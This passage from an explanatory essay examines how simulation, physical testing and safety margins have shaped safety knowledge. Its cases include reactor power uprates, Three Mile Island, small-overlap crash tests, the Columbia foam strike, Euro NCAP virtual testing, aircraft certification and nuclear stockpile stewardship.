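With a meter that reduces the error to 1%, an owner can raise the licensed power by 1% without changing the accident calculation, since 101 × 1.01 is about 102. *Final Rule* (Travers, 2000), a paper by the chief of staff operations at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records that Comanche Peak 2, a reactor in Texas, received a 1% increase on this basis in September 1999. Other owners wanted the same, and in June 2000 the NRC changed the rule so that they would not each need an exemption.

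Better measurement prompted the change, but accident research made it easier to accept. The NRC cited experiments since 1974 suggesting that Appendix K overestimated the peak cladding temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. The agency expected each extra 1% of power to raise that temperature by only about 15°F (8°C).

This seems to remove waste. The calculation uses the same assumed power as before, so the calculated temperature is also the same, and the plant produces more electricity because its operators know its actual power more precisely. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, argued that better measurement also made plants safer, because they were less likely to exceed the power assumed in the calculation.

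The NRC did not accept that argument. A reactor licensed for higher power runs harder, so its fuel would be hotter in an accident, whatever the calculation assumes. The agency conceded that power increases might reduce the overall margin of safety, though "probably only slightly", but its summary of the same rule promised not to compromise that margin. Both statements can be defended if the summary meant the distance to the legal limit and the concession meant the distance to real damage. The distance to damage is what matters to people living near the plant, and by that measure the owners had traded a little safety for output.

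The NRC also had trouble finding out what the 2% was for. According to the 1974 rule, it covered "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that there were others. The agency found no explanation for the number in the documents of the original hearings. An earlier draft of the rule had mentioned only instrumentation error, and nobody could say who had changed the wording or why. When the NRC asked the public whether the margin had any other purpose, nobody named one. But the only replies came from four utilities, the industry's own institute and a company that made the new flow meters, all of which supported the change.

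The NRC did set some limits. It rejected the industry's request that an owner whose measurement error turned out to be larger than 2% be allowed to offset it with the pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in Appendix K. The NRC said such an owner should correct the problem, for example by lowering the reactor's power, or do a full best-estimate analysis. Otherwise owners could have used the same large margin to excuse one error after another.

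A 1% power increase uses very little of a margin of hundreds of degrees, so the argument that the margin was wasteful is the stronger one here. The NRC has since approved increases of up to 20% at some plants, but those usually require new turbines, pumps or other large equipment, and better analysis only partly explains them. The same margin also has to cover errors that nobody has discovered yet. For example, Argonne found that cladding can turn brittle earlier after years in a reactor, which engineers could not have allowed for separately when they wrote the 1974 limits.

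### Lighter structures

Engineers make the same exchange with weight. In the steel bar from the first worked example, the stress is 6M/(bh²), where M is the bending moment, b the width and h the height. An engineer who thinks the true stress could be 25% higher than calculated has to make the bar strong enough for 1.25 times the calculated stress. If a better program reduces that possible error to 10%, the height can be multiplied by √(1.10/1.25), a reduction of about 6%. The 20-millimetre bar becomes 18.8 millimetres high and weighs 6% less.

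As with Sleipner's walls, the thinner bar is as safe as the old one only if the program is as accurate as it seems. If the true stress were 20% higher than calculated, the old bar would still be strong enough, but the new one would not.

Engineers can also put the saved weight back where it does more good. A carmaker that finds unnecessary steel in the floor can use it to strengthen the posts beside the doors, making the car safer without making it heavier. Boeing used some of the benefit of CFD to make the wing thicker and some to make the plane faster. A crash rating gives carmakers a reason to use at least part of the gain for safety, because buyers can see the result. The owner of a reactor that already meets the temperature limit has no such reason. A plant that would stay 600°F below the limit earns no more than one that would stay 500°F below it, while each extra 1% of power brings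 in money every day.

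## Whether simulation can reveal a failure nobody has modelled

A simulation calculates what follows from a given event, so somebody has to think of the event first. When a reactor owner reports a margin of 600°F, that figure was calculated for a particular accident, and a car's crash rating applies to the collisions that somebody chose to rate. Neither result is much evidence about other accidents. This may be the biggest weakness in the claim that simulation helped engineers learn about safety sooner, because they can run thousands of cases a week and still leave out an accident that later kills people.

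### The small leak at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurised water reactor in Pennsylvania. The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. An indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that coolant escaped for more than two hours.

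Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But the operators judged how much water was in the system by the level in the pressuriser. Because the leak was at the top of that tank, water rose into it while the reactor was losing coolant, so the level looked too high. The operators feared the system would fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute (about 3,800 litres) to less than 100. The core boiled partly dry, and about half of it melted.

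*Attitudes and Practices*, a part of the commission's report, describes a "preoccupation" with large pipe breaks. Regulators and the industry had asked what the worst equipment failure would be, studied it diligently and assumed that a plant able to survive it could survive anything smaller. That was reasonable for the equipment, since pumps can keep up with a small leak more easily than with a large one. But a large break happens so fast that automatic systems have to do everything, whereas a small leak gives people hours to help or interfere. A calculation in which the emergency pumps keep running can't show what happens when an operator turns them down.

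The researchers in Idaho soon changed their programme. EG&G Idaho's *Quarterly Technical Progress Report on Water Reactor Safety Programs* (1980) covers April to June 1980, about a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. That quarter the Semiscale team, which had mostly studied large breaks, ran four small-break tests and two in which the plant loses all electrical power. The LOFT team cut off the water supply to the steam generators, which is how the accident had begun. Analysts also calculated the outcomes of two small-break tests on another rig before seeing the results.

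In July 1979 the NRC told operators to stop the main coolant pumps at once during a small leak. Calculations by the reactor manufacturers had indicated that running the pumps could push more water out of the break and leave the core uncovered if the pumps later stopped. Semiscale experiments then simulated a 10-centimetre break with the pumps stopped early, stopped late and left running. Stopping the pumps made the leak faster at first, because cold emergency water, which escapes quickly, collected near the break. Later, when the top of the vessel had drained, steam reached the break and slowed the loss. This change in the pumps' effect during the accident would have been hard to guess from the large-break work or common sense.

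Later Semiscale tests, summarised in a separate EG&G Idaho report, included a stuck-open valve like the one at Three Mile Island. Idaho National Laboratory records that LOFT simulated the accident itself. In its action plan, the NRC also called on the industry to make its small-break models more realistic, and by 1988 the agency had reported in the Federal Register that this had happened.

Researchers could change direction quickly in 1979 and 1980 because the rigs, instruments and codes already existed. Once they knew which accident to study, they needed only months to begin, whereas LOFT had taken a decade or more to get ready.

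### A quarter of the car's front

The front of a typical car has two lengthwise steel rails that crumple to absorb energy. They leave about a fifth of the car's width on each side unprotected. If the corner of the car hits a tree, the impact misses the rail, pushes the wheel back towards the driver's feet and bends the pillar that holds the door hinges.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began testing this kind of collision. In the test, a car travelling at 40 miles an hour (64 km/h) hits a rigid barrier that covers 25% of its front, on the driver's side. In the institute's older test the barrier covers 40%, enough to involve a rail, and almost all new cars did well in it.

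Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012) lists the first 11 results. Two cars were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. BMW's 3 Series was marginal, while the Mercedes C-Class and Audi A4 were poor. BMW was then introducing its first car developed without crash prototypes, and its simulations may well have been accurate for every collision BMW had set out to study. In Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash*, the IIHS's president said that most carmakers designed their vehicles to do very well in the existing tests.

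The idea for the new test came from investigations of real crashes. *The Incidence and Severity of Small Overlap Frontal Crashes in NASS-CDS* traces it to 1993, when Swedish researchers reported that severe partial-overlap crashes made up 3% of frontal crashes but caused 14% of moderate or worse injuries. Volvo had been running similar tests since the late 1980s, and its S60 had the strongest structure of the 11 cars. Other researchers took little notice until further Swedish studies appeared in 2003 and 2004. In 2009 the IIHS found that these collisions accounted for about a quarter of serious frontal crashes in cars with good ratings in its older test.

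The IIHS designed its test by crashing real cars. *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (2013) describes 16 full-scale crashes of three car models in up to six arrangements of barriers and other cars. The Volvo did best in every arrangement it faced, which suggested that a car strengthened for one test would also do better in similar crashes. However, the dummies recorded no high head-injury readings, although the head is the second most commonly injured part of the body in real crashes of this type. Dummies move forward less than people do, so even a physical test can miss something that the accident records show.

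Some people doubted that the hazard deserved this much attention. Prasad and colleagues compared photographs of damaged cars with the results of the IIHS test and estimated that crashes like the one in the test caused only about 4% to 8% of serious or fatal injuries to drivers in frontal crashes. Their estimate was lower than the IIHS's largely because they used a stricter definition. Carmakers that had ignored corner crashes could therefore say they had put their effort into more common ones.

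Carmakers still responded quickly. *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012) reports that by the end of the year Subaru, Volkswagen, Nissan and Ford had each changed cars already in production. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) counts 97 vehicles that 13 manufacturers had structurally changed, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) puts the share at two-thirds for 2017 models as a whole. Manufacturers typically strengthened the passenger compartment and extended the side airbags further forward.

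Good publicity gave carmakers a reason to hurry. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, found that 158 dealers sold 376 S60s in the week after the results, up from 267 the week before. That is a very short period, but competitors would notice an increase of that size.

The changes seem to have saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 and finds that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The institute was evaluating its own programme, and the better-rated cars may also have been safer in other ways. But the figure covers all frontal crashes, so the benefit in corner crashes is probably larger.

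In 2016 the IIHS took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crash-tested them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches (33 centimetres) further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's. Ford strengthened the Escape on the driver's side for 2017, and The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that it rated poor on the passenger's side.

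An engineer with a working model of the driver-side crash can move the barrier to the other side in an afternoon. Toyota and Ford presumably had such models, so they probably could have discovered the weakness. Either nobody simulated the passenger-side crash, or somebody did and the company saw no reason to act. The IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. After it announced that it might also rate the passenger's side, 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated on that side earned a good result.

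### Foam 400 times larger than the tests

NASA's engineers knew to ask how badly the space shuttle Columbia was damaged, but they had no model they could use to find out. During the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 750 feet (230 metres) a second. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how a team tried to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit.

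They used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Boeing had fitted it to impact tests. The depth is proportional to

d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3),

where L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, V is its speed at right angles to the tile and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Other terms account for the density of the debris and the strength of the tile.

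The test pieces had a volume of at most 3 cubic inches. The board's best estimate for the foam was 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), which is 400 times as large, and the team's own largest estimate was 640 times as large. The foam's speed, density and proportions were all within the range of the tests, but the analysts entered a diameter of 6 inches when the limit was 2. If nothing else changes, the formula predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long as for a test cylinder 3/8 of an inch across and 3 inches long. Nobody had checked whether real foam behaves like that.

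Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this partly because Crater did not account for a dense layer at the bottom of each tile that is much stronger than the rest. They also regarded Crater as conservative because it had predicted more damage than occurred in tests, but the debris in those tests was hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit the shuttle.

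A second formula covered the hard carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. It came from tests with ice and indicated that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the paths the team considered possible, the foam hit a leading-edge panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed it further. Boeing and NASA had not approved the more detailed finite element codes for this work, because checking them against tests would take too long.

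The team most wanted a photograph of the wing. Engineers asked for military images, but managers cancelled the request, partly because nobody could show that the images were a "mandatory" requirement. The engineers were supposed to prove they needed the images using an analysis that wasn't reliable without them. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts.

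Crater predicted damage to the tiles, but the foam had hit the leading edge, so the model did not find the hole. Still, a team would have had a better chance of finding it by treating an alarming result from an untested range as a reason to inspect the shuttle, rather than as an exaggeration.

In July the investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a leading-edge panel. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that it made a hole about 400 millimetres across, which surprised the people running the test. NASA had never tested large debris because it did not believe that any could hit the shuttle. Yet three months before Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam had dented equipment on a booster of another shuttle. That piece measured roughly 4 by 5 by 12 inches, or 240 cubic inches, which was 80 times the limit of the tests.

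### Calculations that found the danger first

Calculation has sometimes revealed a hazard before anyone was hurt, so simulation deserves more credit than these cases suggest. Three Mile Island is an example. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, used event trees, which start with something going wrong and branch each time a safety system either works or fails. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a small leak happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, a large break happens once in 10,000, and emergency cooling fails in one case out of 100. Small leaks then lead to damage once in 100,000 reactor-years and large breaks once in a million. Small leaks cause damage ten times as often because they happen ten times as often.

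The study concluded that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed substantially to the total risk. In 1978 Harold Lewis led a review that criticised the NRC for not sufficiently reflecting this in its research and rules. The same year Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out how a very small leak could fill the pressuriser and mislead operators into turning off the emergency water. His analysis reached the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor well before the accident there, but it didn't reach the plant's operators.

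So people had discovered both the general danger and the particular mechanism by calculation. The analysts who drew up the event tree found the danger because they combined failures systematically instead of asking only about the worst one. After the accident, EG&G Idaho's analysts drew up an event tree for a loss of outside power at the Zion plant near Chicago, then used reactor codes to calculate how the reactor would respond to some of the more probable chains of events.

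Other methods let the computer do more of the searching. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and NASA used one called adaptive stress testing on ACAS X, a new system that warns pilots of impending collisions. Random simulation takes about a million runs to find a failure that occurs once in a million encounters. Their program instead learned how to make the system fail. It controlled how the simulated aircraft and pilots behaved, and was rewarded when two planes came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically and penalised for unlikely behaviour. It found plausible near-collisions while the system was still in development, and the designers could study how each one came about.

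Such a search can turn up combinations that no engineer would have thought of, but it can't include anything the modellers left out. If simulated pilots never misread a display, the search will never produce a crash caused by a misread display. Varying the inputs also won't correct wrong physics, as with the early cooling in LOFT's core. The corner crash would have been much easier to find. A program that shifted the barrier sideways would soon have reached 25% overlap, and the rails, wheels and door pillars were already in the model. The simulation's predictions might still have been poor, because doors and hinges can tear in such a crash, and older models didn't include tearing.

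### Finding a hazard and fixing it

The dates suggest that discovering a hazard and fixing it are separate jobs, and that simulation helps more with the second.

| Hazard | Early warning | What forced a response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor leak | Risk study, 1975; Michelson's analysis, 1978 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | A series of small-break tests within about a year |
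| Corner crash | Swedish crash study, 1993 | Public ratings, August 2012 | Some cars changed within months; two-thirds of 2017 models rated good |
| Large foam debris | Foam strikes on earlier flights | Loss of Columbia, February 2003 | Test reproduced the hole in five months |

Carmakers took about five years to fix most of the corner-crash problem, after some nineteen years in which the published evidence had little effect. The IIHS had given them a precise target by specifying a barrier, a speed and a set of measurements. With a target like that, a company can try one reinforcement after another on a computer, and the fast loop Thomke and Fujimoto describe should save a great deal of time. The IIHS lists what the manufacturers changed but not how they arrived at those changes, so we can only guess how much simulation contributed.

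Faster computers would not have shortened the nineteen years by much. Volvo learned about corner crashes by examining wrecks, and other companies could have read its results. In all three cases, somebody had evidence of the danger months or years before the organisations responsible acted on it. More simulation could have added to that evidence, but Michelson's analysis was already correct and did not lead to any change in time.

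This account relies partly on hindsight. Investigators look for early warnings after a disaster and usually find some, while people forget the warnings that came to nothing. In 1993 a carmaker could not have known that corner crashes would matter more than a dozen other concerns in the literature, and a later German study of insurance cases concluded that such crashes were of little importance for deaths. A fair estimate of how long discovery takes would have to include false alarms, so these three cases are not enough to produce one.

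Fixing a known hazard isn't always fast either. NASA spent two and a half years redesigning the fuel tank and preparing to fly again. On the next flight, in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank. It missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flying for almost a year.

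## How much physical testing a trusted model still needs

If experiments limit how fast safety knowledge matures, as the third view holds, engineers should still need experiments even for officially trusted models. Car ratings are a good test of this. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crashes new cars and publishes star ratings for buyers. Since January 2026 it has also awarded points for simulated frontal crashes, and its rules specify what a carmaker must do before a simulation counts.

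### Points for a simulated crash

Euro NCAP adopted simulation slowly. *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts* (Klug, Ressi and colleagues) traces the organisation's first use of it to 2009, when computer models of the human body helped set up physical tests of car fronts that deploy to protect pedestrians. In 2019 Euro NCAP formed a working group on simulating the people inside the car. The group began with far-side impacts, in which something hits the passenger's side and the driver swings across the car towards it. Carmakers have submitted far-side simulations since 2024, but Euro NCAP initially only monitored the results. It did not award points for simulation until 2026, seven years after the working group began, although German carmakers had simulated a full-car crash in 1986.

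Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) assigns 5 of the 40 points for frontal impacts to sled tests and 5 to simulations. A sled test uses a bare car body fitted with front seats, belts, airbags and dummies. The sled reproduces the deceleration of a crash, but the body doesn't crumple, so the test mainly shows how well the belts and airbags work. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2026) bases another 8 points on far-side simulations. Simulations therefore account for at most 13 of the 100 points for protection in a crash, while four full-scale crash tests still account for more than half.

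Klug and colleagues say Euro NCAP's simulations are meant to cover more situations without adding to the burden of physical testing. The frontal simulations use dummies the size of a small woman, an average man and a large man, at 35, 50 and 56 km/h. Euro NCAP is using simulation to study each car more thoroughly, much as Volkswagen and Porsche engineers have done.

### How a model earns its points

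For frontal impacts, Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) requires the carmaker to simulate five cases, each with a driver and a passenger, and upload the results at least two weeks before the sled tests. A laboratory then runs two of the five cases on a real sled. The carmaker may not change the model during the procedure, including its materials, airbags and software version. It may change only what differs between cases, such as the dummy's position and the sled's deceleration. The carmaker therefore has to predict the test results and cannot calibrate the model to them.

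Euro NCAP then scores how closely each simulated curve follows the measured one, with 1 for a perfect match. Many sensors measure in three directions, so Euro NCAP weights each direction's score by its peak in the physical test. If a dummy's head peaks at 50 g forwards, 10 g sideways and 20 g vertically, the weights are 50/80, 10/80 and 20/80. If the three curves score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the sensor scores 0.65, and the poor sideways match has little effect because its weight is small. The sensors in the head, chest and pelvis, on the sled and on the shoulder belt must each score above 0.5.

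In a second check on the injury measures, Euro NCAP divides each one by its limit. If the physical result is at least half the limit, the simulated and physical ratios must differ by less than 30 percentage points. This tolerance is fairly generous. At 56 km/h, the limit for chest compression in the small female dummy is 42 millimetres. If the sled test gives 30 millimetres and the simulation 20, the ratios are 71% and 48%, so the model passes this check. Suppose the model underestimates compression by the same amount for the same dummy in the driver's seat, a case that the carmaker only simulates. The simulated 20 millimetres would earn full marks for the chest, whereas the true 30 would earn 40%.

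Euro NCAP is stricter about predictions for its full-scale crashes. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that carmakers may submit predicted results for these crashes too, but Euro NCAP uses a prediction in the rating only if it is close to the measurement, and otherwise uses the measurement. For the small dummy's chest, the tolerance works out at about 1.3 millimetres. Euro NCAP can be this strict because it has a measurement to use instead, which it doesn't have for cases that a carmaker only simulates.

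When a model fails, the carmaker has to show that the test differed from the simulation in physical details, such as the belt's position. Euro NCAP may then let the carmaker repeat the two simulations with only those details corrected. If the model still fails, the carmaker loses the virtual points.

These rules give a rough measure of how much physical testing a model needs. Two sled tests support three simulation-only cases in frontal impacts and six in far-side impacts. The carmaker has to pay for new sled tests for each new car it wants rated this way, however well its software did on the last one.

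### What the pilot tests found

Klug and colleagues tried the frontal procedure on a small SUV with a combustion engine and a larger electric one, and compared the results with three pilots in China. The acceleration sensors in the dummies all scored above 0.6, except those in the head and chest on the passenger's side of the smaller SUV, which scored above 0.5.

The simulations were much worse for the lower legs. The sensor for how far the knee slides reached 0.5 in only two configurations, and the Chinese pilots had the same problem. In the first car, the simulations greatly overestimated one measure of the load on the lower shin. In the second, they greatly underestimated it in the one case where the load was high. No single correction can fix errors in both directions, whereas Euro NCAP could have added a margin if the simulations had always been too optimistic. The researchers suspected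 the dummies, the models of the dummies, the models of the footwell and ordinary variation between tests, but could not tell how much each contributed. Euro NCAP has excluded lower-leg results from virtual testing for now and awards those points by default unless a dummy in a physical test exceeds the shin limit.

The hardware produced some smaller surprises. In one simulation, the seat belt lay across the small female dummy in a position the laboratory could not reproduce, because the real belt slid to a different part of the chest. In one car, the steering column collapsed by a very different amount on the sled than in the simulation, for no obvious reason.

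The threshold of 0.5 is partly a compromise. Klug and colleagues write that it had to be high enough for people to trust the simulations and low enough for the industry to reach with reasonable effort. The European associations of carmakers and parts suppliers helped pay for the pilots. A threshold set this way may still be sensible, but it isn't a measured boundary between good and bad predictions.

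Physical tests are imperfect too, and simulation can sometimes correct them. Ellway and colleagues report that slightly moving the arm of the dummy used for side impacts can double the compression of its top rib from 20 to 40 millimetres, which would raise the estimated risk of a chest injury from 0% to 50%. Some manufacturers have designed systems that lift the dummy's arm out of the way. Euro NCAP now allows a more lenient assessment of that rib if the carmaker uses a simulated human body to show that a real person would not be at greater risk.

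### Random checks and simulated people

For frontal impacts, carmakers know in advance which two cases will be tested on the sled, so a company could tune its model to those two and neglect the rest. Since 2026, Euro NCAP has prevented this for far-side impacts by choosing the physical tests at random after the carmaker has submitted all eight simulations. It picks one of the two main cases and one of the six variations, with one involving a moving barrier and the other a pole, which leaves six possible pairs. The score still comes from the simulations, so that the random choice doesn't help or hurt any carmaker. Klug and colleagues expect random selection for frontal impacts by 2029.

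Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP wants to apply the idea more widely. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, he proposes replacing fixed tests with a range of speeds and configurations, within which Euro NCAP will "test whatever we think is interesting to test". The corner crash shows why this is attractive, because most carmakers had designed for the 40% overlap test they knew was coming.

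Random selection works only if somebody can physically run the selected case. Euro NCAP also plans to score simulations with human body models by 2029, and these can't be checked that way because nobody can put a living person on the sled. The models may predict injury better than a dummy can, and they can represent people for whom no suitable dummy exists, such as a woman of average size in a frontal crash. Carmakers already have to submit one such simulation in 2026 or lose half of the points available for virtual testing.

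Researchers can check the pieces separately. They compare the human model with earlier experiments on donated bodies, and the car model with sled tests using dummies. Nobody tests the combination of a human body with this particular seat, belt and airbag. In reactor terms, Euro NCAP would have the separate-effects tests but not the integral test, and LOFT's unpredicted early quench came from interactions between parts of the system. Klug and colleagues hope to address this by qualifying each human model beforehand and tracing it through every simulation so that nobody can alter it between cases. These are good precautions against cheating and careless errors, but they can't reveal an injury mechanism that the human model leaves out.

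### Wings close to the stall

Aircraft designers trust CFD in cruise, where the air follows the surface of the wing. An aircraft has to fly slowly to land, so the pilot extends slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back and raises the nose. As the nose rises, lift increases up to a maximum, beyond which the air breaks away from the wing and the wing stalls. Rumsey (2024), a NASA researcher, says the field has been "struggling for many years" to predict this kind of flow accurately and consistently. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has held workshops on the problem since 2010, where many teams compute the flow over the same wing.

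The fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop took place in August 2024. Its *Committee Summary* (2024), a preliminary analysis, reports how widely the predicted lift coefficients varied for three versions of an airliner with its slats out. The lift coefficient measures the lift a wing produces at a given speed, and the organisers expect two wind tunnels to agree on it within about 0.01.

| Method | Scatter at low angles | Scatter near maximum lift |
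|---|---|---|
| Formula for the average effect of all turbulence | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| Hybrid, which computes large eddies away from the surface | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| Computes large eddies, with a formula next to the surface | 0.02 to 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

The two newer methods are clearly better near maximum lift, but even an error of 0.19 in the maximum lift coefficient matters for safety. In steady flight the lift equals the weight, so the lowest speed at which the wing can hold the aircraft up is V = √(2W/ρSC), where W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the maximum lift coefficient. If designers think C is 2.5 and it is really 2.31, the aircraft will stall at a speed 4% higher than they expect. With an error of 0.47 the difference is 11%.

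The plain wing and body, without slats or flaps, turned out to be one of the harder cases to predict, although the organisers had hoped that simpler shapes would be easier. Adding the slats brought the predictions closer to the measurements, and adding the flaps made them worse again. In a separate exercise on a plain wing, the calculations that used a formula for the flow next to the surface seemed to settle on two different answers as the teams refined their grids, with lift coefficients of about 1.02 and 1.08. There were no measurements for this wing, and verification can't establish which answer is right.

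A finer grid didn't always help on the full wing either. One very fine calculation settled on too little lift near the maximum, while a coarser one came closer because it treated the flow over the slats as smooth rather than turbulent. The committee doubted that the second method could yet predict a result that nobody had measured. It also found no obvious improvement in agreement with measurements since the fourth workshop, when specialists in grids and in flow programs began working closely together (Rumsey, Slotnick and Woeber, *HLPW-4/GMGW-3*). One possible reason is that more teams took part with more programs, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the field.

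### Certifying an aircraft by analysis

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show the authorities that it meets the safety rules, partly through months of test flights. These flights can be dangerous. Keith Button's *Aerospace America* article on replacing some of them opens with an accident in April 2011. Two pilots and two engineers were practising a take-off on one engine in a Gulfstream G650 business jet. Close to the runway, the wing stalled at a lower angle than the company had predicted, and all four died.

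The accident supports the case for better simulation and the case for physical testing. If engineers could calculate the stall reliably, nobody would need to fly so close to it. But the company had relied on a wrong estimate of the stall, and a flight exposed the error.

Certification by analysis means replacing some of these tests with calculations while keeping the same level of safety. In *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025) write that certification is still "fundamentally built upon physical testing", although their employers, Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, would all like to see more certification by analysis. They point to nuclear power as an industry that already certifies by analysis because tests are so risky and expensive. Individual plants are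 certified this way, but the reactor codes themselves depend on physical tests at LOFT and other rigs.

The main success so far is modest. Since the early 2000s, authorities have accepted CFD calculations showing that adding a large antenna to the top of the fuselage won't cause dangerous vibration. The antenna sits under a streamlined cover called a radome, and the aircraft is already in service. Because it has passed its flight tests, the calculation only has to deal with a small change, which keeps the new design about as close to a validated range as a new design can be.

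Bekemeyer and colleagues have set other researchers a problem of this kind, involving a radome about 3 metres long on a standard research aircraft. Participants have until January 2027 to calculate the air loads in conditions from normal cruise to a dive at 96% of the speed of sound, work out whether the attachments will hold, and state how uncertain their answers are. The organisers admit that the structural part is academic, because approved methods for antennas already exist and other hazards, such as bird strikes, affect the design more than air loads do. They chose an easy case so that participants could concentrate on the method for stating uncertainty.

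The harder cases lack that method. By definition, nobody has validated the model for the flights that manufacturers most want to skip. Somebody also has to decide how much confidence is enough, and the organisers left this out because it needs much more discussion with the authorities. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, still lists flight test among the roughly 19 disciplines on the team that examines a large new aircraft.

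### Two wings that surprised their makers

Simulation has a better record of predicting structural strength than stall, because strength is easier to calculate. The rules require an airliner's structure to survive 1.5 times the limit load, the highest load that engineers expect in service. Manufacturers prove that it can by pulling the wings of a full-size airframe upwards with jacks.

In February 2006, Airbus ran this test on the A380. The wing broke between the two engines before reaching the required 1.5 times the limit load, though it had passed 1.45. Airbus said that the result was within 3% of the target and showed how accurate its finite element model was. Both points are fair, but Airbus had designed the wing with almost no strength beyond the requirement, so an error of a few per cent was enough to fail the test. The company added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement and relied on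 calculations corrected by the test instead of breaking a second wing. By comparison, the Boeing 777's wing had held until 1.54 times the limit load in 1995.

The Boeing 787 had a more local problem. A test in the spring of 2009 revealed strain at the wing joint that delayed the first flight. The computer model had underestimated how the load concentrated where the stiffeners inside the wing skin end at this joint. Boeing reinforced 34 of these stiffener ends, repeated the test, and first flew the 787 in December 2009, almost six months later than it had planned that June. In March 2010 the repaired design passed the full test at 1.5 times the limit load.

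Neither error was large enough to make a crash likely in normal service. Engineers found both on the ground, in the last and most expensive kind of test. By then, the results of many smaller tests on materials and parts had matched the models' predictions well enough for the companies to build the aircraft. The 787's joint also shows the limits of experience, because Boeing's decades of success were with metal wings and the 787's wing was mostly carbon fibre.

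### Weapons without explosive tests

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of relying on models. The United States halted explosive testing in September 1992, after 1,054 tests. The weapons keep ageing as their plutonium decays and their plastics and explosives slowly change. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories have to tell the president whether the stockpile is safe and reliable, and whether they need a test to be sure. They base their answer largely on simulations run on some of the world's fastest computers.

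The simulations depend first on data from past tests. Before 1992, designers often adjusted a code until it matched a particular test, which was good enough when they could soon run another. Afterwards, the laboratories reanalysed the old measurements and tried to reproduce many different tests with the same physics, without adjusting the code for each one, because errors that cancel out in one explosion are unlikely to cancel out in dozens.

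They also built new experiments. At Los Alamos, researchers detonate the explosives around a dummy core of another metal and X-ray it as it collapses. In tunnels in Nevada, they use real plutonium but keep the experiment too small to sustain a chain reaction. In California, the National Ignition Facility heats tiny capsules with lasers to study matter at the temperatures and pressures inside a weapon. To study ageing, researchers mixed weapons plutonium with a form that decays much faster, so that a few years in the laboratory caused as much damage as decades of normal ageing. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed that work in 2006 and concluded that the plutonium cores of most weapon types should last at least a century.

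The laboratories summarise their confidence by dividing the margin by the uncertainty. Suppose a weapon's first stage must release a certain energy to set off the second, and the model predicts 20% more than that minimum, with an uncertainty of 8%. The ratio is 2.5. If ageing lowers the margin to 10%, the ratio falls to 1.25, and a further loss would bring it too close to 1 for the laboratories to be confident that the weapon would work. The weak point is the 8% uncertainty, which comes from comparing the codes with old tests and partial experiments. It would not include an effect that appears only when a whole, aged weapon explodes.

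The laboratories have maintained the stockpile without nuclear explosive tests for over thirty years, which is a strong example for people who believe that simulation can replace testing. But nobody has exploded one of the aged weapons to check whether the yearly assessments were right. The laboratories have also mostly kept the nuclear parts close to designs that they tested before 1992. They would have much less to rely on with a substantially new design, because the archive of past tests describes the old ones. An organisation without such an archive couldn't copy this approach, however fast its computers were.

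### Learned substitutes for simulations

Engineers are now training machine-learning models to imitate simulations. After training on many simulated examples, such a model can estimate the flow around a new shape in seconds, where the simulation might need hours or days. This would let designers examine far more shapes, but the model also reproduces the simulation's errors. Its error against reality can be as large as the simulation's error plus its own error in imitating the simulation. For example, if a model matches its training data to within 0.01 in lift coefficient, but the simulations that produced the data are off by 0.15 near the stall, the model may be off by 0.16.

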